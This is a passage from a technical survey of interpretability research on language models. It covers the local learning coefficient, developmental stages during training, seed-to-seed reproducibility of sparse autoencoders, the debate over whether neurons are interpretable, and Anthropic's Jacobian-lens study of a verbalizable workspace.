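| $(u+v)^4$ | A strip with width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

In the second case, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights act as a single parameter. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. Twice the LLC is therefore a rough count of the parameters the model effectively uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that two models with similar training losses can have different LLCs.

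#### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which does not settle on one set of weights but assigns a probability to every setting according to how well it explains $n$ examples. The learner favours the region of the landscape with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss in that region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 657, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 10,000 examples they are about 5,092 and 4,776, and the complex solution wins. The preference switches at about 3,200 examples. At that point the loss drops and the LLC jumps, although the amount of data has grown smoothly.

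This is the theoretical reason to expect learning in stages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent, the method used to train language models. For a transformer, the switch between solutions is therefore an analogy that experiments have to test.

#### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint $w^*$, let the weights wander nearby, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

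$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The average is over weight settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ acts like a spring that holds the weights near the checkpoint. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples by adding random noise to ordinary gradient steps. If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, the estimate is low. If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the loss rises by 0.05 on average, the estimate is 50.

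The formula assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. Nobody knows the true LLC for transformers. Researchers who use the estimator therefore trust the ordering of two estimates more than their exact values.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They looked for plateaus, moments when the estimate briefly stopped changing, and used these to divide training into stages. A rise between two plateaus means that the data constrain the weights more tightly than before, and a fall means that more of the weights are free to vary. The researchers then looked for changes in the model within each stage:

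| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use token position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed, and the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | From 17,000 | They found no significant change |

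Two of the boundaries fell around the formation of the induction circuit, although the estimate required no description of an induction head. The heads began connecting to each other in stage 2, before any sign of the circuit appeared in the model's attention patterns or predictions. The researchers found similar stages with other seeds.

They repeated the analysis with a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. This model also went through five stages. In two of them, the LLC fell while the model got worse on unusually large inputs but kept improving on typical ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero in the same period, which may partly explain why the LLC fell.

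The word "drives" in the study's title is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers compared timings but did not alter the landscape to see whether the circuits would form differently. They also looked for a matching change after finding each stage, and some match is likely when there are enough measures to choose from. Their theory mainly explains increases in the LLC, so the decreases still need an explanation. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to interpret the changes the method detects.

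#### One attention head at a time

A narrower version of the estimate is easier to interpret. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of two-layer model, but varied only one head's weights at a time and held the rest of the network fixed. The curves of the heads' estimates over training started out alike and then separated, and grouping them by shape gave the same groups as classifying the heads by function. In the second layer, heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower estimates than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

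Wang and colleagues also computed the loss on different kinds of text. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLC estimates on the full mix of training text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. This suggested that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, the researchers removed each head and read the passages where predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters. The LLC estimates indicated that the heads differed, but the researchers needed ablation and examples to identify how.

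### Larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To check the estimates, they compressed the models, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and measured how far they could go before the loss rose by a set amount. If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, rounding them should do little harm. Models with higher LLC estimates were harder to compress, and for rounding, the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports using the estimate to measure overall complexity, but not to detect particular structures. *Math for AI safety*, published in September 2026, says that researchers have so far tracked LLC jumps only in relatively small networks, and that validation is preliminary.

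The studies by Hoogland, Wang and Urdshals all involved researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that specialises in this approach. Researchers outside Timaeus, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), tested the approach in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used ablations and other interventions to find a circuit of 26 components (heads and MLP layers) that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model uses to close nested brackets. They then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

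The standard sampling method did not stay local. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues tightened the spring enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the spring and gave no information about the loss. The researchers therefore drew small random changes directly, kept only those that preserved the predictions, and used them to compute the average curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights move slightly.

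Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing that component. Most of this came from a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's own damage was replaced with the median for all components. Scaling a component's output slightly up or down and measuring how much the predictions changed gave a far better guide, with a correlation of 0.97, but this is itself close to a mild ablation.

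The connection was also weaker outside the artificial task. At the end of training, a sampled LLC estimate ranked components by importance with a correlation of 0.64 on strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit. The standard sampler's estimates still tracked the formation of one learned representation, the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did. Estimates from large models may therefore contain information about training without measuring the quantity that the theory defines.

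### What the architecture provides before training

Any of these measures can pick up structure that existed before training. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made the untrained network central to their analysis. They studied Olmo 3 7B at step 0, step 471,000 and step 1.41 million, the end of its main pretraining stage, and compared it with finished Llama and Gemma models.

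They worked with each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in the layer's input on its output:

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives the effect of a change at the bottom of the network on the final state. (Anthropic's workspace paper uses an averaged Jacobian as a way to read internal states.)

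| Measurement in Olmo 3 7B | Step 0 | Step 1.41 million |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of all layers multiplied together | 326 | 42 |
| Overlap of main input and output directions, early layers | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| The same, middle layers | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| The same, late layers | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Layers that amplify entries linked to several groups | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

In the first row, effective rank drops roughly eightfold, which shows that training makes the network funnel small changes into far fewer directions. The true drop may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions, which limits the value for the untrained network. The final effective ranks were about 7 in Llama and 6 in Gemma. Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in treating effective rank as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass through the network. Four active directions can have an effective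 rank of 1.2, and Li and colleagues' ablations show that a model may depend on the weaker directions.

The overlap rows compare the 64 input directions a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions where the amplified signal appears. In an untrained network, the two sets nearly coincide in the middle and late layers. Training changes this most in the early and middle layers, which learn to move signals into new directions. The close overlap in late layers is mostly there from the start, so someone who studied only the finished model could mistake it for a result of training.

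Groups of residual-stream entries whose values rise and fall together accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size in all 32 layers, both before and after training. The effect was stronger in the untrained control than in any trained model, so it is not evidence of learned organisation. During training, a link did develop between an entry's place among the groups and how strongly the layer amplified it. Entries connected to several groups received extra amplification in none of the layers at step 0, in 14 at step 471,000 and in 24 at the end.

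To find the source of the funnelling, the researchers split each Jacobian into a part that stretches or rotates signals and a part that feeds one direction into another. Removing the second part from every layer raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model and hardly changed it in the untrained one. They made this change only in the matrices they multiplied, not in a running model, so the result does not show how it would affect predictions.

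They also calculated each Jacobian by passing a single token's state through the layer without any other tokens. Attention therefore could not move information between positions, so the matrices leave out the process that induction heads depend on.

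## Whether a finding belongs to the model, the training run or the method

Many of the results described so far come from one training run, which one group analysed once with one method. If a crosscoder trained on Pythia shows a plural-noun feature forming at step 1,000, language models in general may learn plurals at that stage. But the feature could also be peculiar to that run of Pythia, or to that fit of the crosscoder. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing one thing and repeating the work:

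| What changes | What stays the same | If the result disappears, it probably belonged to |
|---|---|---|
| The seed of the analysis, such as the autoencoder's starting weights | The model and the method | One fit |
| The seed of the model | The training recipe and the method | One training run |
| The method | The model | The method |

Refitting a dictionary can take a few hours on one processor, but retraining a language model costs as much as the original run. Public repeats of whole training runs therefore exist mainly for small models.

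### Training the same model again

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each to test how much depends on the seed. With the original runs, that makes ten runs for each size, each with a different seed. The 45 new runs have about 7,000 public checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of every training batch, so a difference between two of these runs may come from either.

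Accuracy at a given size barely depended on the seed, but the individual answers depended on it a good deal more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so two models with a kappa of 0.5 agree on about 62% of questions. Two finished models can therefore have the same score but answer more than a third of the questions differently. Agreement may peak early because models at that stage predict mostly from word frequencies, which hardly vary between runs.

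The researchers also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, from parts of speech to sentiment. The probes began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with similar curves for every seed. This supports the timing of other Pythia findings, since induction heads and most crosscoder features also begin to form around step 1,000. However, the probes show only that the information becomes available at about the same time in every run, and the heads or features that supply it could still differ between runs.

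All ten seeds also share a dataset and a learning-rate schedule. The probes' directions changed most in the first 10,000 steps and then settled, roughly in line with the learning rate. Extra seeds can't show whether this pattern is general to language models or specific to the Pythia recipe, because every run used that recipe.

Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, were unstable. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To see what distinguished them, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with a few statistics and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two unstable runs went back to earlier states as their performance dropped sharply. Just before that, the singular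 values of their weight matrices had become unusually spread out, and the spread then collapsed. On these numbers, a researcher who trained a single model of this size would have a one-in-five chance of getting an unstable run, and might mistake the drop in performance for a normal stage of development.

Some of the variation between seeds may come from the tests. Scores for gender bias varied widely, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small, unreliable benchmarks explain this better than real differences in bias.

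*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar patterns of response recur along individual entries of the residual stream in separately trained language models. There was no obvious reason to expect this, since a model can rotate its residual stream freely and a single entry need not mean the same thing in two models. The effect is close to zero in networks with random weights, so training must produce nearly all of it. The paper suggests that some entries receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and take on those neurons' responses, but it leaves testing this to future work.

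### Fitting the same dictionary again

The random seed used to train a sparse autoencoder strongly affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

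The order of entries is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each entry in the first dictionary with a different entry in the second and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in this 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so the threshold is far above chance. Only 42% of the entries were shared.

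In a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30% of their entries. Larger dictionaries and more active entries per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

Earlier results had seemed more repeatable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which found more than 90% of entries shared, used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own tests, autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty also overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of the most active entries. Researchers who choose the fixed-number design to avoid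 the shrinkage that makes weak features look absent may therefore lose some repeatability.

Paulo and Belrose also found that a fixed seed can make agreement look better than it is. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and the two researchers think the matching probably depended on this.

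#### What the unmatched entries are

Entries that only one autoencoder finds can still reflect real patterns. One example from Paulo and Belrose responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Predictions of where it would fire, based on a description of it, scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Any single run is therefore likely to miss some real patterns. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be read as a full list of the features a model uses.

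Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, accept that dictionaries differ but question how much the differences matter. They score each feature by the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. If six of eight other runs contain a counterpart, for example, the estimate is 0.75. Across several models, layers and autoencoder designs, stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, a description that fits the Supreme Court feature well.

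Their explanation is that separate runs can find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Suppose a model represents some rare pattern in three dimensions. One autoencoder may describe that space with three perpendicular directions, while another includes the diagonal between them. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it fails the 0.7 test even though it lies entirely within the space the first autoencoder found. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial model whose true features they knew.

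This makes the 42% less worrying for anyone studying what a model mostly does. It is less reassuring if the aim is to find a rare behaviour, because a feature that matters once in a million texts also has little effect on average.

If dictionaries disagree partly because they are trained separately, researchers could instead train one dictionary on several models, as a crosscoder is trained on several checkpoints. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the variance that separate autoencoders explained. The activations of its entries were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of entries from separate autoencoders that were matched after training.

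Some of this agreement comes from the training procedure. When entries are selected jointly across all the models, the same entries fire in each by construction, and under that rule an earlier method called SPARC had higher correlations than SharedSAE. When Ognev and colleagues selected entries separately for each model, SharedSAE did better than every other method they tested, but the loss still rewarded entries from one model that could reconstruct another. They claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models. Separate training can make one concept look like two, and joint training can merge two loosely related concepts into one entry, so someone comparing models needs to know which error their method is more likely to make.

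### Random networks and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They cite the sparse autoencoder results on random networks, as well as studies in which probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of such networks.

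A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. If a researcher tests each head for a link to some behaviour, with a 5% chance of a false positive per test, about 51 heads will pass even if none is involved.

If a method gives a plausible result on a random network, the same result on a trained network may still be true, but the evidence of learning is the difference between the two. PolyPythias makes this comparison in its probe measurements. An ordinary probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels, so van der Wal and colleagues used a measure that counted each probe's complexity as well as its errors. They then divided this measure by its value for the same task at step 0, before training. A ratio near 1 means that training has made the information no easier to extract, and a lower ratio means that training has made it easier.

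Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. They emphasise identifiability, which is whether the available data could single out one explanation. Often the data can't. Suppose a model can use either of two heads, A and B, to detect whether a subject is plural. Removing either head alone does no harm, which suggests that neither matters. If everything except A is disabled, the model still succeeds, which suggests that A is the circuit, but the same test with B suggests that B is the circuit. These conclusions contradict each other, though each follows from a standard experiment done correctly. Removing both heads at once would reveal the redundancy, but a large model has too many combinations of heads to test them all.

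The example is artificial, but real models also contain heads with overlapping functions, as Trott and Rivière found for ambiguous words. The algorithm can be ambiguous too, since transformers can solve modular addition in either of two ways that give the same answers. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may therefore be only one of several sufficient explanations. To show that the model uses that circuit, a researcher has to find a case in which rival explanations lead to different predictions.

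### Neurons or learned features

If dictionaries vary from one fit to the next, a researcher might prefer units that need no fitting, such as MLP neurons. Many researchers gave up on these neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated things, which superposition seemed to explain. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability startup Goodfire argued that giving up on them had been a mistake.

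#### Goodfire's case

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* begins with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network containing a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

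He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable in the original, but he judges that 99–100% are in the new version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one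 counts as a single thing.

He argues that neurons seem to have mixed meanings because, as they develop during training, they extend to material related to what they already detect. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection would look arbitrary in the finished model, but the checkpoints show how it formed. Repeating the training run with different seeds could test this idea. Similar combinations should recur if neurons grow into related material, but they should mostly differ if networks pack unrelated concepts together wherever they fit.

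In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more systematic tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those units at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the other components involved and found that most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description undid 73% of the reparable damage from removing it.

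The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would score well against it even if it couldn't distinguish Colorado from Utah. The 73% is a stricter test of the descriptions, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

#### What a neuron writes

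*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by a different method. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so they could read that vector with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

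In about 1% or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote a certain Gospel. It has two unrelated meanings when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output, because it adds "John" both times. The automatic description of its inputs does not mention the name.

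The 1% is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and a different one elsewhere would not count unless it also contributed both together. The result therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, and it isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

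#### Objections and the case for dictionaries

A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have so many more neurons:

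| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out a block of neurons that every token passes through. When inneratom-ai include that block, they calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. They also found that neurons in two other models of this type looked selective largely because each neuron receives only tokens the model has already sorted. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, which sorts tokens differently.

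A full explanation of one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is readable. Explaining a particular contrast can take far fewer. Yao and colleagues accounted for half of the choice between "is" and "are" with a few dozen neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related objection that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts studied, while a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations.

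Other reactions were blunter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Goodfire has been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

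The argument for learned dictionaries is that they can separate the jobs a neuron does in different contexts. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic made this argument two months before the essay, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), but added that even perfect features would not make a model's weights easy to read. All features pass through the same narrow residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection that does nothing useful.

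Dictionaries can also reveal similarities between networks that a comparison of neurons misses. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced neurons with sparse autoencoder features in toy and vision models, and the measured similarity between networks typically rose. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that individual neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations of the image network AlexNet than combinations of neurons did. Neither result answers the question for current language models, and AlexNet has the kind of old design that Cammarata blames for messy neurons.

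Part of the disagreement comes from treating mixed neurons and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition, for instance when features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with individual neurons. Superposition may also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream requires much more compression. This division is plausible because a deep model has far more neurons than its stream has dimensions. If it holds, Goodfire could be largely right about neurons, and dictionaries could still be necessary for the stream.

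The practical results so far don't clearly favour either side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### How large a change between checkpoints has to be

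These results affect every comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a researcher trains separate dictionaries on two late checkpoints of the small Pythia model and finds that they share 40% of their entries. Nearly all of the 60% difference could come from fitting the dictionaries rather than from changes in the model's features, because Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries for a single checkpoint shared only 42%.

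Variation between seeds provides a similar baseline for behaviour. In PolyPythias, a model's answers at step 10,000 agreed with its own final answers at a kappa of about 0.5, about the same as the agreement between finished models with different seeds. More than 130,000 further training steps therefore changed the answers about as much as a different seed would have.

For a numerical measurement, such as the number of neurons in a circuit, a researcher can estimate the baseline by repeating the fit and by changing the sample of texts. If the two errors are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{fit}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ at each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of

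$$\sigma_{\Delta} = \sqrt{2\,\big(\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{text}}^2\big)}$$

With errors of 3 and 4 neurons, $\sigma_{\Delta}$ is about 7, so a drop of 5 neurons is no evidence of change. Using the same texts at both checkpoints cancels part of the sampling error. An outside test of Anthropic's workspace finding measures a noise floor of this kind for readouts of Olmo 3.

A change that clears this threshold is probably real in the run studied. To claim that training generally produces it, the researcher has to measure the change in several runs and compare the average with its standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the change across $n$ runs. If the circuit shrinks by an average of 5 neurons across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is about 1.9 and the shrinkage is convincing. A drop of 5 neurons in a single run could easily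 be due to the random seed.

Researchers can match neurons across checkpoints without a second network, because neuron 700 at one checkpoint is the same unit as neuron 700 at the next. Shone and Dunlap used this to compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, looking for those responsible for behaviour that fine-tuning had added. But a neuron could gain or lose roles during training, as attention heads in Pythia did, so researchers still have to check what it does at each checkpoint.

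## What Anthropic reported about a workspace inside Claude

Commercial developers can study their own models in ways that outsiders cannot. In July 2026, Anthropic released one such study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It describes a small set of internal states that Claude models can report, call up on request and use as intermediate steps in reasoning. The paper compares these states to the global workspace of neuroscience, a theory in which many specialised brain processes work separately and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared channel with limited capacity.

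The paper came with an announcement for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and three invited commentaries, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Most of the experiments study finished models, especially Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only a few compare models at different stages of training, and the announcement's wording can suggest more than those comparisons establish.

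### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for internal states that the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates which words a small change in an internal state would make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A tiny change to it alters the final state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. A Jacobian matrix describes this effect across all the remaining layers, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for one layer at a time.

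The Jacobian for a single text partly reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to pretraining text, and obtained one square matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by that layer's matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, normalisation and unembedding:

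$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model say. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.1 in nearly every text, and a push along another direction raises it by 0.9 in one text and lowers it by 0.9 in the next. The second direction has larger effects, but they cancel in the average, so only the first contributes to the readout.

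For Sonnet 4.5 the researchers measured effects on the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. A lens built from only ten passages already outperformed two older readouts. One of these, the logit lens, skips the matrix and applies the unembedding directly, which works in late layers but gives uninterpretable fragments in earlier ones. The other, the tuned lens, uses a map trained to predict the model's output, and it tends to report the answer too soon. On a question that the model answers by way of Mars, the J-lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 onward. (Layer numbers in the study run from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the model's depth.)

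### The J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can reproduce practically any state. It would mean nothing to call a state special because J-lens vectors can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative amounts. With $v_i$ as the J-lens vectors and $k$ as the permitted number, the J-space is the set of states

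$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| = k$$

If a three-dimensional stream had only a few J-lens vectors, the J-space for $k=1$ would be a few rays from the origin. For $k=2$, it would be the flat wedges between pairs of those rays, and most points would lie outside it. The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less and say this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For any state, a search procedure looks for a good approximation in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the state and that approximation.

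This resembles a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary instead of a separate training run. The J-lens has no random starting weights, so it avoids the problem Paulo and Belrose found, where a new seed produces a different dictionary. It can still vary with the texts used to compute its average.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". At intermediate layers the J-lens lists "spider", which occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this state, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and computed

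$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts, $c$, of the two vectors that best describe the part of the state lying in their plane, and $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. If the state contains 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it will contain 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant" after the swap. The part of the state at right angles to that plane stays the same. After this swap at every position in the prompt, the model answered "6".

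On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps moved the predicted new answer to first place in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of an intermediate, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than direct swaps of the answer, such as "8", so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it overlaps with the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

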